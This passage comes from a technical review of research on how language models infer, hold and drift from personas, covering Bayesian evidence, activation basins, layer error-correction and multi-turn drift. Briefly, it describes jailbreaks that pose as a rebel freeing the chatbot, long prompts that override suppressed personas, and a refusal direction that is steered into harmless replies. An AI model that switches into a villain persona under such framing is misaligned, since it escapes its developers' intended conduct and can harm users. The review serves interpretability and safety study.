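Bigelow and colleagues inferred the model's belief from its answers, whereas Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for it in the activations. They first trained small networks on simple random sequences, such as rolls of one of three loaded dice. The networks received the rolls but not the identity of the die. The researchers knew how each die was loaded, so after every roll they could calculate the correct probability that each die was the one being rolled.

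They computed a vector for each die from the average activation after many rolls. Earlier in a sequence, the activation was close to a weighted average of the three vectors, and the weights closely tracked the correct probabilities. When they replaced the weights with random ones, the network's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice. So a network can represent probabilities over the values of a discrete hidden variable as a continuous position, here a point in a triangle with one die at each corner.

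Yan and colleagues repeated the measurement in Llama 3.1 8B with personas for psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness. Each prompt listed N statements by one character, such as "I don't really care what others think about me", and ended with the line "Another statement about myself:". Each persona's vector was the average activation at the end of that line over three prompts with 128 statements each. On new prompts, they found the weights, adding up to 1, that best reproduced the activation from the three vectors. The table gives the results for psychopathy at layer 6. R² is the share of the activation's variation that the three vectors account for.

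| Statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| R² | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

Averaged over the three personas, the final weight was 0.96, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave nearly the same figure. The rising weight resembles a growing belief, but nobody knows the correct probabilities for a pretrained model, so Yan and colleagues call the evidence qualitative. The weights at intermediate numbers of statements are more informative than the first and last, which are partly a product of the method. With no statements, the weights are 1/3 by construction. With 128, the new prompts have the same length and persona as those that defined the vectors, so the weight should be near 1 if the network represents such prompts consistently in any way.

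That path is surprisingly gradual. If each statement were just twice as likely to come from a psychopath as from either of the others, the correct probability of psychopathy after 16 statements would be above 99.9%, but the weight was 0.60. In another test, Yan and colleagues mixed psychopathic statements with statements about science, 32 in all, and the weight on psychopathy rose almost in proportion to its share of the statements (a correlation of 0.985). With 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones, an ideal observer choosing between the two pure personas would be nearly certain of psychopathy, because at the same two-to-one ratio the 16 extra statements would favour it by 65,536 to 1.

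The model may be representing a wider range of characters, since a psychopath can also like science. The weight may also measure the mix of subjects in the prompt rather than a belief about its author. In Qwen, the researchers found the clearest separation at layer 1, which is early for a judgment about character but not for a summary of vocabulary. They have not yet steered a pretrained model along these vectors, so it is unclear whether the model uses this measure.

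Experiments with small networks also suggest that "selection" may not always be the right word. When Yan and colleagues trained a network on many different random processes, it learned to handle processes it had never seen, using a nearly separate part of its activation space. In one experiment, suppressing the directions for three familiar processes eliminated the benefit of context for those processes, but reduced it by only 13% for new ones. Suppressing the other directions removed almost all of the benefit for new processes and 2% of it for familiar ones. If chat models work similarly, a model might build a character unlike any in its training data from the conversation rather than select it from a stock of personas.

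### When a model reads its own replies

In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the text it infers its persona from. Whether this makes the persona drift depends on how the software chooses each token.

Suppose there are two personas, A and B, and a marker phrase that A produces with probability 0.8 at each step and B with probability 0.2. The model's initial belief in A is 0.7, so it predicts the marker with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the marker appears, the belief in A rises to 0.56/0.62 = 0.903. If it doesn't, the belief falls to 0.14/0.38 = 0.368. When the software samples from the model's predicted probabilities, the average belief after one step is 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.70, the same as before the step.

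Many applications instead sharpen the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises the marker's probability from 0.62 to 0.73, but the model still updates as if the text had been sampled from the original probabilities.

| Belief in A before | Average belief after one step, faithful | Average belief after one step, temperature 0.5 |
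|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Sharpening therefore gives inference two attractors, certainty in A and certainty in B, with the boundary between them at 0.5. Suppose that a stray remark lowers the belief in A from 0.95 to 0.7. The belief tends to recover under sharpened sampling, whereas under faithful sampling it stays at 0.7 on average.

A faithful sampler also settles on one persona. As the text grows, its belief in persona A approaches 1 or 0, and if that belief starts at 0.7, the sampler settles on A in 70% of conversations. This share rises to about 79% at a temperature of 0.5, and to 100% if the software always picks the most likely token. A model that settles into a character and stays there is therefore not necessarily in a basin. Evidence for a basin would be that the model settles on the leading character more often than its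 starting belief implies, or that its belief tends to recover after a disturbance.

Sharpening can weaken the leading persona. Suppose A produces the marker with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.1. The marker is unlikely under both, so sharpening makes it rarer, and its absence is evidence for B. If the belief in A starts at 0.7, it falls to about 0.66 on average. The average belief shifts towards B from any uncertain starting point. A low temperature may therefore favour a bland character over one whose distinctive phrases are rare.

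### Are bad characters absorbing states?

According to an older argument, a chatbot will drift towards bad characters in particular. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Nardo calls the well-behaved character that developers want Luigi, and its opposite Waluigi. The essay claims that training a model to have a property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. One reason it gives is that rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Another is that a detailed description of a character almost completely specifies its opposite, which has the same traits reversed.

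Nardo conjectured that Waluigis are attractors. A chatbot instructed to denounce croissants might sincerely hate them, or it might be a Waluigi that secretly loves them. Denouncing croissants is consistent with both characters, but declaring love for them even once permanently rules out the sincere hater. Nardo argued that if the chatbot has some chance of making that declaration at every step, it must eventually do so, and the model will then be stuck with the Waluigi.

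A reply to the essay gives a counterexample. Luigi always outputs "A", while Waluigi outputs "A" or "B" with equal probability. The model initially assigns each a 50% probability. Every "A" is twice as likely under Luigi, so it doubles the odds of Luigi. The chance of a "B" at each step shrinks so quickly that the chance of ever seeing one is only 50%, the same as the initial probability of Waluigi.

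If a model samples from its unaltered predicted probabilities, conditions on the whole conversation and reads only its own text, the chance that it ever reveals a villain cannot exceed the probability it assigned to villains at the start. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, at most 1 conversation in 1,000 would reveal a villain. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the chance in the Luigi example from 50% to about 15%, because "B" is always the less likely output. The Waluigi is an absorbing state here because the model cannot leave it, but it is not an attractor because nothing draws the model towards it.

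Another reply partly rescues Nardo's argument on the grounds that models have limited memory. Suppose that the model can read only the last 10 outputs, and that Waluigi, once exposed, outputs "B" forever. Ten "A"s in a row reduce the probability of Waluigi to 1/1,025, but further "A"s can't reduce it more because older ones drop out of memory. The chance of a "B" then stays at about 1 in 2,050 per step, so a "B" is almost certain within 10,000 steps. But with a memory of 100 outputs, the probability of Waluigi would fall below 1 in 10³⁰, and the switch would practically never happen. Real tokens carry much weaker evidence than the outputs in this example, so the lower limit on this probability could be far higher for a real model.

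Nardo conceded in the discussion that the switch is not inevitable, because a model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word. The essay's observational evidence is also weak. Nardo notes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned rude and was never seen to turn polite again, but people are more likely to publish conversations that end badly. A hidden-variable account also predicts that rudeness will persist while the rude replies remain in the transcript, even if there is no special pull towards bad characters.

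Users can still bring out a villain, because the limit on a faithful sampler does not apply to text that someone else writes. Nardo describes jailbreaks in which the user poses as a rebel who has come to free the chatbot. Such a message would be much more common in stories where the chatbot is secretly a rebel too, so one message could considerably raise the odds of that persona.

### System prompts, long prompts and contrary evidence

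If the persona is an inferred variable, a system prompt is evidence about the whole document, including who wrote it. Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives the example of a prompt describing a character with an IQ of 9,000. Such exaggerated praise is more typical of bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make silly mistakes, than of accurate biography. The prompt could therefore make the model's answers less accurate. If the prompt only pushed the model along a "smart" direction, more praise should produce more of the trait. The post reports no controlled test, but comparing answers under modest and absurd praise would be easy.

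A long enough prompt should overcome any finite prior if the evidence keeps accumulating. Bigelow and colleagues confirmed this for personas that post-training suppresses, which the models matched almost perfectly within 128 examples. A developer can strengthen the prior against a persona so that more examples are needed, but a user with enough room in the prompt can supply them.

Contrary evidence should be able to reverse the change. With n examples for a persona and n′ against it, the assumptions of Bigelow and colleagues imply an evidence term of γ(n − n′)/(n + n′)^α, so twenty answers from each side would cancel. They did not test this, because all their examples supported the persona. Researchers could test it by presenting the same 40 answers in different orders.

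### Where models depart from ideal updating

The diminishing effect of examples may reflect a broader set of alternatives rather than a departure from Bayes' rule. If the alternative to a psychopath is somebody who answers every question at random, each psychopathic answer doubles the odds in favor of a psychopath, and 127 of them give odds of 2¹²⁷ to 1. If the alternative is instead a person who gives psychopathic answers at some unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, the same 127 answers give odds of only 128 to 1, because they are also evidence that this person's rate is high. Even a perfect reasoner would then gain less and less from each example. Researchers would have to know which alternatives a model considers to show that it falls short of the ideal.

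The idea that steering changes the prior fails more clearly when steering is strong. If steering only changed the prior, enough of it should make the persona certain. Instead, Bigelow and colleagues found that at high strengths the probability of an answer that matched the persona returned to about 50%, even after many examples. Strong steering apparently moves activations outside the range the network can use. Even moderate steering worked well at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini. Steering therefore acts like a change in the prior only within limits.

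The form of the evidence also matters. When Yan and colleagues used yes-or-no questions instead of lists of statements, and five personas instead of three, the weight on the correct persona levelled off at about 0.7 in Llama. They suggest that short answers reveal less about a character than full statements do, which an ideal observer would also take into account. Across different numbers of examples, the weight correlated at 0.92 with the log odds of the model's answers. But both quantities rise as examples accumulate, so the correlation alone does not show that one causes the other.

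Bigelow and colleagues also note that their equation fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts. They compare this to groups of people, whose average judgment can be close to optimal even when most individuals reason poorly. The equation may therefore let a developer predict the share of conversations in which a villain appears after 20 examples, but not whether a particular conversation will switch at the fifth example or the fiftieth. To test whether the equation also holds for single conversations, researchers would have to measure the log odds after each example in one fixed sequence and compare the size of each change with the strength of that example as evidence.

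## Do a network's layers pull activations back after a disturbance?

If a persona is an attractor, the model should return to it after a disturbance. The fastest return would happen while the model processes a single token, with later layers undoing a change made at an earlier one.

### What "attractor" can mean in a stack of layers

A contraction is a rule that brings any two states closer together. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) gives the example x → rx + b, where r lies between 0 and 1. With r = 0.8 and b = 1, applying the rule repeatedly makes every starting value approach 5, which the rule leaves unchanged because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5.

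Because a network's layers differ, b would change at every step. Two starting values would still approach each other, with less than 0.1% of their initial difference left after 32 steps, but the value they move toward would keep changing. A stack of 32 layers can therefore erase a disturbance without having an attractor in the strict sense. Across layers, "attractor" can only mean that disturbed activations end up close to where the undisturbed ones go.

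A network's layers cannot shrink every difference between activations, or all texts would lead to nearly the same prediction. Error correction has to shrink only the differences that carry no meaning.

The layers' combined effect must also be nonlinear for there to be more than one basin. A chain of purely linear steps is itself linear, so moving an activation steadily from one point to another would move the output steadily too, with no boundary on the way. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites evidence that the activations of neighbouring layers are related almost linearly, which makes it reasonable to treat the layers as similar steps of one process. Separate basins therefore have to come from small departures from linearity that add up over many layers.

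### Layers that cancel each other's output

The most direct evidence of correction comes from models processing ordinary text, with no disturbance. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions would average almost exactly 0. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.

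Patrawala and colleagues then doubled one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B, and the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution instead, some layers added a vector in the same direction as the removed contribution.

For small disturbances, a layer's response is approximately linear. If δ is a disturbance along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the layer adds λδ, so the disturbance becomes (1 + λ)δ. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the main directions of the earlier layer's contribution fell into two groups. The next layer nearly cancelled disturbances in the first group, where λ was near −1, and made those in the second about one and a half times as large, because λ was near 0.5.

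The layers erase some disturbances and amplify others. A push along a persona vector could belong to either group, and Patrawala and colleagues did not test such a push. They suggest that correction helps explain why steering often needs very large vectors, since the next layer's correction begins to weaken once a contribution has more than doubled.

### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured the combined effect of nearly all the layers. They took two prompts and recorded the last-token activation of each after the first layer, A and B. They then replaced A with A + α(B − A), ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final activation moved as α rose from 0 to 1.

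Two prompts described a house at the end of a street and differed only in the last word, "very" or "in". As activations in Qwen2 0.5B moved from those of one prompt to those of the other, the output barely changed at first, jumped partway through, then barely changed again. Researchers call the stretches with little change activation plateaus, and the post *Activation plateaus* notes that they raise questions about whether features are continuous. For two similar prompts, ending in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and similar ones in the same region.

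The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained networks showed almost none, so the regions form during training. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not. Because they measured only the last layer's output, the experiment does not show whether a disturbance shrinks a little at each layer or disappears at a single threshold.

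The effect of a disturbance also depends on its direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated layer 2 activations towards a chosen direction in six models and measured the effect near the end of the network. They found directions for 33 concepts, such as gender, wealth and various languages, by subtracting average activations for contrasting prompts ("He ran home" and "She ran home"). Persona vectors come from the same kind of subtraction. Small rotations had little effect in any direction, but in Gemma 2 9B, rotations towards wealth or gender had more effect than equally large rotations towards random directions.

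They also compared single directions with mixtures of two. If layers filter out noise but let features through, a mixture should need a larger push than either feature alone. They measured this with an exponent p, which is 2 if mixtures need no extra push. It averaged 2.42 for the concept directions and between 2.03 and 2.05 for the random controls. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture must be about 6% larger than a push along one direction to have the same effect, after adjusting for the network's sensitivity to each direction. The difference is small but appeared in all six models.

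If persona vectors behave like these concept directions, the layers should resist a push along a persona vector less than they resist random noise. A network's robustness to noise is therefore poor evidence that its layers hold a persona in place.

### Two earlier claims of attractors

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tested whether activations in Llama 3.1 8B move back towards their normal path after being displaced. They used PCA to find a plane that captured much of the variation across texts and layers, laid a grid of points on it, and replaced the model's activation with each point in turn. They then followed the activation through the next 12 half-layers, recording it before each attention step and each feedforward step. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activation tended to come back towards its normal path. After replacements at layer 0, it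 often ended up far away, and the results at layer 31 were worse still.

Fernando and Guitchounts's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the "lower layers", but the best recoveries were in the middle. The poor result at layer 31 is unsurprising, since the model has only 32 layers and almost none were left to make a correction. The experiment used only one prompt, a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Because the PCA combined all the layers, the plane may mainly show how activations change with depth rather than how they differ between texts. An activation could therefore return to the usual path in this plane and still have lost its content. Fernando and Guitchounts use the cautious term "pseudo-attractor".

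In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) make the stronger claim about the same model. They propose that its layers act as contractions that draw each prompt's activations towards an attractor for its concept. They found that prompts about one subject have similar activations at certain layers, even when they share few words. Questions about *The Lord of the Rings* and *Harry Potter* formed separate groups at layer 24, and programming languages did so at layer 19.

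In practice, their attractor is the average activation of the prompts about a concept. They also fitted a separate contraction for each concept to carry its prompts from layer 0 to their later position, whereas a real network applies the same layers to every prompt. Any tight group allows such a fit, because a map that sends everything to the group's average is a contraction. The evidence is therefore about clusters, as with Vasilenko's identity document, and the main experiments did not disturb an activation to see whether it returned.

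The averages are still useful for steering. Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 cut a toxicity score for Llama 2 7B from 71.6 to 37.7. But a direction can change behaviour whether or not it leads to an attractor. English split into two "attractors" when Chytas and Singh combined datasets with different styles, so what counts as one concept depends on the sample.

### Probing activations with a circle

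Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, provide the most detailed evidence for basins. They draw a circle through an activation x and pass every point on it through one or more layers. The circle is

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, x̂ is x scaled to length one, and u is a unit vector at right angles to x. At θ = 0 the point is x itself. Every point on the circle has the same length, which prevents the size of the activation from affecting the comparison.

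The layers turn the circle into a closed curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). The speed of this curve, ‖dη/dθ‖, measures how much a small change in angle moves the output. The layers pack neighbouring points together where the speed is low and spread them apart where it is high. Finlayson and colleagues call a low-speed region between two peaks a "basin".

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that synthetic activations lack the plateaus of natural ones. A later study compared natural activations, taken from web pages and other documents, with three kinds of synthetic ones: activations pointing in random directions, activations made by shuffling each coordinate among natural activations, and samples from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones.

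Natural activations grew moderately in length as they passed through a layer, while shuffled and normally distributed ones often shrank. At the best layer of each model, this difference alone separated natural from normally distributed activations almost perfectly, with scores of 0.965 for Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 for OLMo 3 7B (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). After several more layers, the synthetic activations grew at nearly the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues infer that the layers had moved them into more natural regions. This is plausible, but activations that grow at the same rate can still be far apart.

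The circle can also pass through two activations. When both were natural, the speed peaked between them, which Finlayson and colleagues call a barrier. Pairs of synthetic activations generally shared a basin, with no barrier between them. Barrier height separated natural from synthetic pairs with scores between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation. Since the synthetic activations had the same average as the natural ones and, in one case, the same covariance, the layers must be responding to finer structure than PCA would reveal.

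It is less certain that these basins attract in the sense of undoing a disturbance, because the speed is relative. Suppose the layers multiply distances by 1.2 inside a region and by 3 at its edge. The region would count as a basin, although every disturbance inside it grows. A single S-shaped function would also produce the pattern. For example, tanh compresses large positive and large negative inputs and stretches those near zero. So a network that selects one of two readings of a word could look like one that repeatedly returns to two resting states.

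### Refusal, languages and steering strength

Finlayson and colleagues also found basins for particular behaviours. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then mapped the expansion around each token of the model's replies. When the model explained why the sky is blue, its activations lay in one basin, and many tokens had a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. When it refused to explain how to poison someone, its activations lay in the refusal basin.

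They then repeated the harmless question and steered only the first token of the reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and most of the later tokens fell in the refusal basin without further steering. This persistence is not evidence that the layers pull activations back, because the start of the refusal was already in the model's context, which makes more refusal likely whether or not the layers have that effect.

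In the more quantitative language experiment, Finlayson and colleagues calculated the average activation at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B for English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia pages. Each language's activations lay in a separate basin, and the English basin was the largest. If steering works by moving an activation across the boundary between two basins, a fixed strength will sometimes move it too little or too far. Their adaptive method therefore searches along the Chinese direction for each token and places the activation at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. The method doesn't change an activation that already seems to be in the Chinese basin.

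The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese or non-Chinese after steering English text. The remaining predictions were neutral tokens, such as punctuation. Each test used 10,000 tokens.

| Steering strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
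| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token | 4.4% | 79.1% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

The paper's introduction reports that the adaptive method produces 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones than the tuned fixed strength. These are relative changes on the other web text, equivalent to 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. On Wikipedia, the gains are only 0.6 and 1.0 points. The adaptive method closes roughly 40% of the gap between the tuned fixed strength and the best possible strength on the other web text, but only about 9% on Wikipedia.

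The improvement shows that the basin's position is useful for deciding how hard to push. It is weaker evidence that the basin itself causes the change of language, because the comparison was only with fixed strengths. Another rule that adjusts the strength for each token, without using basins, might do equally well.

### From tokens to personas

Most of the basins are much smaller than a persona. Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between activations for random tokens in unrelated documents. In an Assistant reply about tax, the activations for "income", "deduct" and a comma might each be in a separate basin. A single persona would then be spread over many basins, and crossing a barrier would often change the next word without changing the character.

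Many tokens in the refusal result had both a compliance basin and a refusal basin, so each token's neighbourhood may still be divided by persona, with an Assistant side and a villain side. But refusal is only one behaviour, and it can change while the persona stays the same. The Assistant answers some requests and refuses others, and a pirate can do the same.

A further difficulty is that Finlayson and colleagues removed the context in some experiments, leaving only the marker at the start of the text, although their norm-growth results were similar with the context in place. They removed it because they attribute error correction mainly to the feedforward part of a layer, which, unlike attention, processes each token separately. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) likewise proposes that the feedforward part can create, move or destabilise the directions in which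 activations come to rest.

Removing the context may remove the persona itself. Beckmann and Butlin changed Qwen's ghost persona by editing the keys and values stored at earlier replies, which are unavailable to a token processed without context. Patrawala and colleagues also found about one more correction per token for every additional 1,000 tokens of context. A persona could therefore be harder to disturb in a conversation than in an isolated token.

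Bigelow and colleagues found that the log odds of a persona's answers changed in proportion to the steering strength, without a plateau at low strengths. This is some evidence against a strong persona basin across layers, because weak steering should have almost no effect if one existed. However, their averages over many prompts could have hidden plateaus of different widths, so the result does not settle the question for single activations.

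### The missing experiment

A direct test would disturb a single activation along a persona vector and follow it through the remaining layers. The model would process a fixed reply, once after an Assistant prompt and once after a villain prompt, so that the words at each token are identical. At one token and one early layer of the Assistant run, the researcher would rotate the activation a towards the villain:

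a′ = a cos α + ‖a‖ d sin α

Here d is the persona vector with its component along a removed and the result scaled to length one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used this rotation for their concept directions. It keeps the activation's length constant, and the angle α sets the size of the push.

At every later layer, the researcher would compare the disturbed activation h′ with the undisturbed activation h in two ways. The first is the relative difference, ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖, which accounts for the growth of activations with depth. If each of 20 layers removed 10% of this difference, about 12% would remain at the end. The second is the component of h′ − h along that layer's persona vector. The researcher needs both measures because later layers could turn the persona signal into a choice of words, which would shrink the persona component while the disturbance was still having its effect. For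 the same reason, the researcher should also check whether the next-token probabilities return to normal.

The controls should include random directions at the same angles, but layers generally process features differently from noise, so a difference between persona and random directions would be weak evidence about personas, whichever way it went. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a better control, averaging the differences between randomly paired activations to get directions with a similar statistical structure but no shared meaning. Testing directions for topic or verb tense as well would show whether any return is specific to personas.

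If the persona is a basin, small pushes should fade, while pushes beyond some angle should leave the activation near the one from the villain run. If it is a continuous factor without a restoring force, about the same fraction of the push should survive at every angle. To find out whether a return comes from the layers or from the context, the researcher would repeat the test with the context removed, and again with the villain's context in place of the Assistant's. If the activation moves towards whichever persona the context supports, attention is supplying the persona again from the context, as the inferred-variable account would predict. If it returns to the Assistant without any context, the layers are pulling it back.

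All of this can be done with existing methods. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have released their code and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, the same model from which Bigelow and colleagues extracted vectors for five personas.

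## Do conversations settle into a persona and stay there?

A network has only a few dozen layers in which to undo a disturbance, but a conversation can run for hundreds of turns. A persona could therefore be stable over a conversation even if no layer pulls activations back. Let dₜ be the model's distance from its usual persona at turn t. Suppose that 30% of this distance disappears each turn, while the user's next message adds a push uₜ:

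dₜ₊₁ = 0.7dₜ + uₜ

If the user stops pushing, 17% of the displacement remains after five turns. If the user instead pushes by 3 every turn, the distance levels off at 10, because the 30% lost each turn then equals the push. Drift can therefore stop growing while the model is still far from its usual persona.

The 0.7 determines how much earlier turns affect the distance. At 0, the distance depends only on the latest message, and at 1, the pushes add up without fading. The table shows the distance after five pushes of 3 and after five more turns without a push.

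| Share of the distance that survives each turn | After five pushes | Five turns later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |

With a share of 0, the distance also stays level while the user keeps pushing. A plateau alone is therefore not evidence of a force that builds up over turns and restores the persona.

If a persona is an attractor, conversations that start differently should converge on the same persona, and the persona should return after a push away from it stops. If there are several attractors, two conversations with the same recent messages can have different personas because of what happened earlier. The recurrence above cannot produce this effect, because it has only one resting point. Earlier messages can also affect the persona without any attractor, since they are evidence about who is speaking.

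### Drift that levels off

Dongre and colleagues measured how far a model diverges from GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for staying on task. Their measure Dₜ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, and it is 0 when the probabilities are the same. They propose the recurrence

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is the systematic tendency to grow or shrink, ηₜ is bounded noise and δₜ is the effect of a reminder. If g(D) = −0.3(D − D*), then 30% of any deviation from the equilibrium D* disappears each turn.

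In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone. The user's requests, such as adding a personal anecdote, conflicted more and more with these rules. In the other task, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing in either task. In the rewriting task, its running average levelled off near 15 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for Llama 3.1 8B.

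Dongre and colleagues also restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. The table gives averages over all turns of the customer task. A judge model scored alignment from 1 to 5.

| Model | Divergence | With reminders | Judge's score | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

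Reminders reduced divergence by 6% to 12% and had a larger effect on the judge's scores. But a reminder is new text that pushes the model back, so the improvement does not show that the model would have recovered without one.

Dongre and colleagues tested for a restoring force by fitting the change in divergence from one turn to the next as a + bDₜ, where Dₜ is the divergence at turn t. If a restoring force removed 30% of the deviation from equilibrium each turn, b would be −0.3. If divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, with each turn independent of the last, b would be −1 and the fit would explain half of the variation in the changes. Without reminders, b was −1.05 for Llama 70B, where the fit explained 49% of the variation, and −1.43 for Llama 8B. They interpret these negative slopes as evidence of a pull towards equilibrium, but independent variation fits the results at least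 as well as a gradual restoring force does.

With reminders, Llama 8B's fitted slope was −2.44, which would mean that each deviation changes sign and grows by 44% at the next turn instead of shrinking. Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 for this model but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 70B. The estimates are probably unreliable, because an eight-turn conversation has only seven changes to fit. The experiments are good evidence against runaway drift in these tasks, but they concern a goal rather than a character.

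### The latest message matters most

Lu and colleagues tracked the persona itself by projecting each reply onto the Assistant Axis. They had other models simulate users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 of each, lasting up to 15 turns. When the user wanted help with code or writing, the model stayed close to the Assistant. It drifted much further when the user talked about emotional problems as if to a therapist, or discussed the nature and self-awareness of AI. This happened in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, and with each of the three models that simulated the user.

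The four kinds of conversation did not converge on a single position, so the Assistant is not an attractor strong enough to overcome every topic. The drift could have built up over many turns, or each message could have had its own immediate effect. To test this, Lu and colleagues embedded 15,000 user messages and used the embeddings to predict the model's position in its next reply. The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position.

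This would put the surviving share of a displacement in the recurrence close to 0. Drift in a therapy conversation would then last because the user keeps writing about painful experiences, not because the model has fallen into a basin. The low figure for movement is compatible with this reading. Ignoring noise, a model without any memory would produce the same 10% if the effects of successive messages correlated at 0.8, since its position would hardly change between turns.

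However, the regression can't rule out that the persona depends on earlier turns. The latest message carries information about earlier ones, because a user who is distressed at turn 10 was probably distressed at turn 9, and may be responding to something the model said. Researchers could separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation by inserting an identical message after different histories.

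The kind of message predicted whether the model stayed in its Assistant persona. It stayed when users asked technical questions or wanted a checklist, editing or practical advice. It moved away when users pressed it to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, requested a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional vulnerability.

### Assigned characters fade

If the Assistant is an attractor, a model playing another character should gradually return to it. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested this in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Models became less faithful to their assigned personas in knowledge, style and consistency. In dialogues about the persona, their answers to general instructions also moved closer in quality to those of models without a persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews similar findings, including substantial drift within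 eight rounds and an eventual return to default behaviour.

This is some of the better evidence for convergence, because different characters fade toward the same default. The return might not require a basin, though. An earlier study by Li and colleagues proposed that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. A 200-token prompt is half of a 400-token context but only 1% of a 20,000-token one. Attention isn't simply proportional to length, but if the prompt loses influence, the model's initial bias toward the Assistant will have more effect. A persona inferred from the prompt would then fade in the same way as one outside the Assistant's basin.

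Faithfulness also declined more steeply in dialogues with a practical goal than in dialogues about the persona. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that practical requests favour the Assistant. Repeating the character description every few rounds could separate the explanations. If the character then lasted, its earlier decline would have come mostly from the prompt's weakening influence.

Models can drift from their default persona even during practical work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on long sessions in which an AI agent writes and runs code. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations, but those conversations lasted at most 15 turns. The models in *ContextEcho* were also continuing another system's transcript, so they may have been adopting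 that system's manner. The benchmark does not show how far they would drift in sessions of their own.

*ContextEcho* also examined compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the persona score changed by −0.03 on average, within the ±0.08 margin that the study had set in advance as no real change. Compaction removes the original wording and the keys and values computed from it, so if drift survives, the summary and the remaining text must be enough to sustain it. But the average could hide a return to the default in the few sessions that had drifted furthest.

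### Models in conversation with themselves

In self-play no human steers the conversation, so any endpoint comes from the model and the conversation's setup. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic described in 2025. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, report that more than 90% of the model's self-play conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with a tiny vocabulary.

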